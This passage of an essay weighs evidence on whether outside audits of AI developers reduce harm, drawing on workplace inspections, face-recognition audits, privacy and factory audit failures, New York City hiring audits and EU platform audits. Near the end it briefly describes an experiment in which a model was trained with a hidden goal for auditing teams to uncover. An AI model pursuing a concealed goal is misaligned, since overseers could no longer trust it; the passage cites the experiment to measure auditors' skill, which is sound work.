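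Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

In such a small field, many qualified auditors will have similar ties. An audit body can keep people away from companies where their partners or close friends work, but a stricter rule might leave it with nobody to send. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic let the team in voluntarily and only a law could stop it from withdrawing access.

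A lead auditor can hire specialists for subjects such as biology and computer security, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But each team may assume another has covered a problem. For example, the biologists might test a filter that blocks dangerous requests while nobody checks which employees can switch it off. To find such gaps early, the lead auditor should name one person responsible for each hazard before the work starts.

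AI can do some of the analysis, but experienced people still have to check it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter, as do expertise and access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of experienced auditors, because once a specialist has written and checked a test, less experienced auditors can run it at every developer, provided the developers cannot see the questions in advance.

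## How to tell whether audits reduce harm

An audit regime exists to make harm rarer or smaller. Overseers often judge it by how much auditing takes place, because reports, site visits and listed faults are easy to count, but auditors can file hundreds of reports without reducing harm.

Companies' own safety figures have the same weakness. TikTok said in its latest risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found it unclear whether this was all of the AI-generated content on the platform. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of that content TikTok labelled.

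An overseer learns more by checking whether each reported fault was fixed and how much harm it could have caused. Suppose auditors list 200 faults at AI developers in a year. The developers say they have fixed 150, an unannounced retest finds that 90 of the fixes work, and 30 of those 90 faults could have seriously hurt someone. The 30 matter most, although the regime's annual report would probably lead with the 200. Even the 30 may overstate the effect of auditing, since the developers might have fixed some of them anyway. To measure that effect, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the audits.

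### Why incident counts mislead

Auditing can raise the number of reported incidents while reducing harm, so that number can be a misleading measure of whether audits work. Suppose developers cause 100 harmful incidents a year and report 30 of them. After audits begin, incidents fall to 80, but developers report 60% of them because they expect someone to check. The official count rises from 30 to 48, even though the actual number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

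This happened in American factories in the late 1980s, when the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

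One solution is to use records that the audit does not affect. Levine's own research used workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that inspectors check. For AI, insurance claims or the security logs of hacked companies could serve the same purpose. Complaints from the public are less reliable. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that complaints about nursing homes predicted how those homes did at later inspections, but also that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets. Someone whose job application was rejected by an AI tool may not know there is anything to complain about.

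The incident count also needs to be adjusted for use. If the use of a chatbot triples while incidents double, the number of incidents per conversation falls by a third, though more people are being hurt.

Counting past incidents cannot settle whether audits prevent catastrophes. If the industry had a 1% chance of causing one each year and audits halved that chance, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without audits and 95% with them. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that audits work. For the worst risks, researchers have to measure something that comes before the harm, such as how many serious faults remain in the systems people use.

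### Random workplace inspections

The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the benefit seemed to last at least five years.

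Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. But their estimate for sales was imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but not which others had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that the agency drew but never inspected. For this reason the US Department of Labor rates the evidence as "moderate", but accepts that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

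The same researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme that used a real lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a smaller effect. Workplaces that the lottery chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 4% fewer if inspectors came. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

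*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper, reports a 9% reduction over five years. It covers a longer period than the earlier estimate, which did not account for the 24% of unchosen workplaces that were inspected within three years anyway. I still give more weight to the smaller figure, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

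Even a 4% reduction can be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an average of 0.8 serious injuries, so each injury avoided cost about $4,250. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where it expected them to prevent the most.

These studies also show how to avoid crediting a programme for safety its members already had. Members of a voluntary OSHA programme have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine told Congress that this proves little, because a company needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. AI developers that volunteer for audits may likewise be safer to begin with.

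In both studies, government inspectors examined the hazard itself and worked for agencies that could impose fines. The results therefore support that kind of outside check, as does the Gujarat experiment, where honest auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory. The results provide much less evidence about auditors whom a company hires to review its paperwork, and certifiers of that kind made no measurable difference under Responsible Care. The studies also leave out deterrence, since they did not measure how the threat of inspection affected firms that were never inspected.

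### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence from AI comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

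In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women.

The auditors had no legal powers or inside access, yet all four conditions held. They looked for the hazard, found it and published their findings, and the companies changed their products. This is evidence against the view that auditors need authority to achieve anything.

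Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they might have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so their software may have improved more on similar photographs than on faces in general. A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because more accurate face recognition can also make surveillance more effective. Public naming works best when outsiders can buy the product and test it, which they cannot do with a model that only a developer's staff use.

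### Audits that missed the hazard

#### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It agreed to outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and hired the accounting firm PwC to do them. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017.

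During those two years, Facebook learned that a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2018, Facebook told the public that the data of up to 87 million people might have been involved. The assessments did not meet the second condition, finding the hazard. PwC checked controls that Facebook had described and relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said about them.

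In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for assessing its privacy programme. The new assessor must do its own sampling and testing, may not rely mainly on managers' statements, and needs the FTC's approval. In 2023 the FTC said that this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt. One company's experience before and after a rule change proves little, but it is what one would expect if distrust helps auditors find faults.

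#### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western clothing brands had visited factories in the building. They had checked matters such as working hours and fire exits, but not whether the building was structurally sound, so the first condition was not met.

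The fourth failed too. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer said the building was unsafe but had no power to keep it closed. Managers ordered people back to work the next morning.

Doing the same kind of audit more carefully would not have helped, though the audits could have been better. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found PwC's factory monitoring had missed major labour violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews that the monitors received.

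After the collapse, more than 200 brands signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Within about five years, factories had fixed most of the hazards. Nobody ran a comparison that would show how many lives this saved, but completed repairs are much better evidence of reduced harm than filed reports.

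#### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants, which were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system throughout this period.

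TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors were looking in the right place, so the audits again failed the second condition. The inspectors did not test implants or examine purchase records. A patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. French regulators discovered the fraud on a visit in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

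TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. This was true, but it is a weak defence for an inspector. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. Surprise matters even without fraud. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients saw cleaner wards during inspection periods.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI systems for bias. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit and post a summary online.

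The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

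For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software is covered. A tool is not covered if, for example, the employer gives its score no more weight than other factors. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

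The published results were suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements, although people in the audit industry had said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the city's fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day.

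Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Many audits were also too incomplete to rely on. About 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator.

Missing data can hide a serious problem. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, but another 30 applicants did not give their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool rejected, it picked 45 of 130 women, and the ratio falls to 0.69. This assumption is extreme, but the reported ratio does not rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations and found that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8.

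In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

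Three of the four conditions were not met here. Auditors did not examine most tools, some employers withheld bad results, and employers did not have to fix or drop biased tools. It is doubtful that the second condition was met, because data were missing. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

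### Platform audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to arrange and pay for a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its legal duties, which include assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content and harm to children. These audits now matter directly for AI developers, because the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

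The latest round of audits shows that an auditor can criticise the company that pays it. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first three conditions held, but the fourth did not, because a platform that disagrees with its auditor can give its reasons and continue as before unless the Commission intervenes.

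The Commission has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations could lead users into "rabbit holes" of harmful content, according to Telecompaper's *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*. It told TikTok to change the feed (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). Comparing such findings with what each platform's auditor said about the same feature would be an easy way to learn which auditors miss serious problems.

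Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms might reduce the work to standard procedures split among subcontractors with little time. This was a forecast. Scott and Jahangir make the more basic point that the audit reports do not address whether users are safe. Auditors check platforms against the risks and duties in the law, so several years of audits could pass without anyone knowing whether fewer children had come to harm.

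### When a bad audit is worse than none

An invented example shows how much one weak condition can cost. Each figure below is the chance that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones have held:

| | Examines the hazard | Finds it | Reports it truthfully | Company acts | Hazards corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound audit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Captured audit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10% |
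| Self-checking | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |

A sound audit corrects almost twice as many hazards as self-checking. But with these numbers, if the auditor starts protecting its client and the chance that it reports truthfully falls below about 47%, the audit corrects fewer hazards than self-checking would.

This comparison assumes that the audit replaces self-checking. If the company does both, and the two miss different hazards, it corrects 41% of hazards with a sound audit and 24% with a captured one. So even a captured audit helps, provided the company keeps up its own checks. But if managers rely on a captured audit and do less self-checking, so that the share of hazards it corrects falls from 16% to below about 6%, the company corrects fewer hazards overall than it did before the audit.

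False assurance can cancel the benefit of an audit even if the company keeps checking for hazards itself. Out of 100 hazards, 84 would remain with self-checking alone and 76 with a captured audit as well. If customers trusted the audit and used the product 12% more, and harm rose in proportion, total harm would be slightly higher than with no audit.

### Judging the auditors hired under the White House accord

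The auditors will report to committees of the six companies' boards, so outsiders may see little of their work. A reader could still look for these signs that the audits are worth something:

- The company names its auditor and says what other work it pays that firm to do.
- A public summary lists the models and hazards that the auditor examined, including models that only staff use, and any access the company refused.
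- The auditor ran tests of its own. PwC's assessments of Facebook show what can happen otherwise.
- Some of the reports contain bad news. If each of the six companies had an even chance of a serious weakness that a good auditor would find, the chance of six clean reports would be 1 in 64.
- The company can name something it changed because of the audit, and someone has checked that the change worked.

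A serious incident will provide a harder test of whether audits reduce harm. The auditor should then say whether it had examined the hazard that caused the incident and, if so, why it missed the danger or what the company did with the warning.

### A study that would measure the effect

There are too few frontier developers to divide into audited and unaudited groups, because a single unusual company could determine the result. But each developer has many separate areas of risk, such as its safeguards against cyberattacks or its handling of users in distress. A study of 10 developers with 12 areas each would have 120 areas to compare.

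A public body could choose six of the twelve areas at each developer by lottery for a thorough audit in the first half of the year. The other six would rely on the developer's own checks until they were audited later. Three months after the first audits, a second team would test the systems in use in all 120 areas, without warning and without knowing which areas the auditors had examined. The difference in serious faults between the two groups would show what auditing adds to self-regulation. The researchers should publish their plan of analysis first, as the OSHA team did.

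If the second team found serious faults in 40% of the unaudited areas and the true rate in audited areas were 20%, a single round would detect the difference about 70% of the time. If audits reduced the rate only to 30%, a single round would detect the difference about 20% of the time, so the study would need several rounds. It might need more rounds than these figures suggest, because areas at the same developer are likely to have similar faults.

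Developers might also apply what they learned from an audit to their unaudited areas, which would make auditing look less useful than it is, or neglect those areas, which would make it look more useful. Testing every area before the lottery would help reveal either problem. The study should leave out dangers so serious that delaying an audit would be reckless, such as help with biological weapons, and auditors should examine those everywhere from the start.

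Researchers could measure auditors' skill by planting faults for them to find. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. If an auditor found 12 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

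To measure harm rather than just count faults, researchers need a larger group of companies, such as the thousands that use AI to screen job applicants or answer customers. A regulator could choose some of them by lottery for early audits, then track lawsuits, insurance claims and complaints among those companies and the rest for several years. There will be too few auditors at first to audit every company, so a lottery would also be a fair way to set the order.
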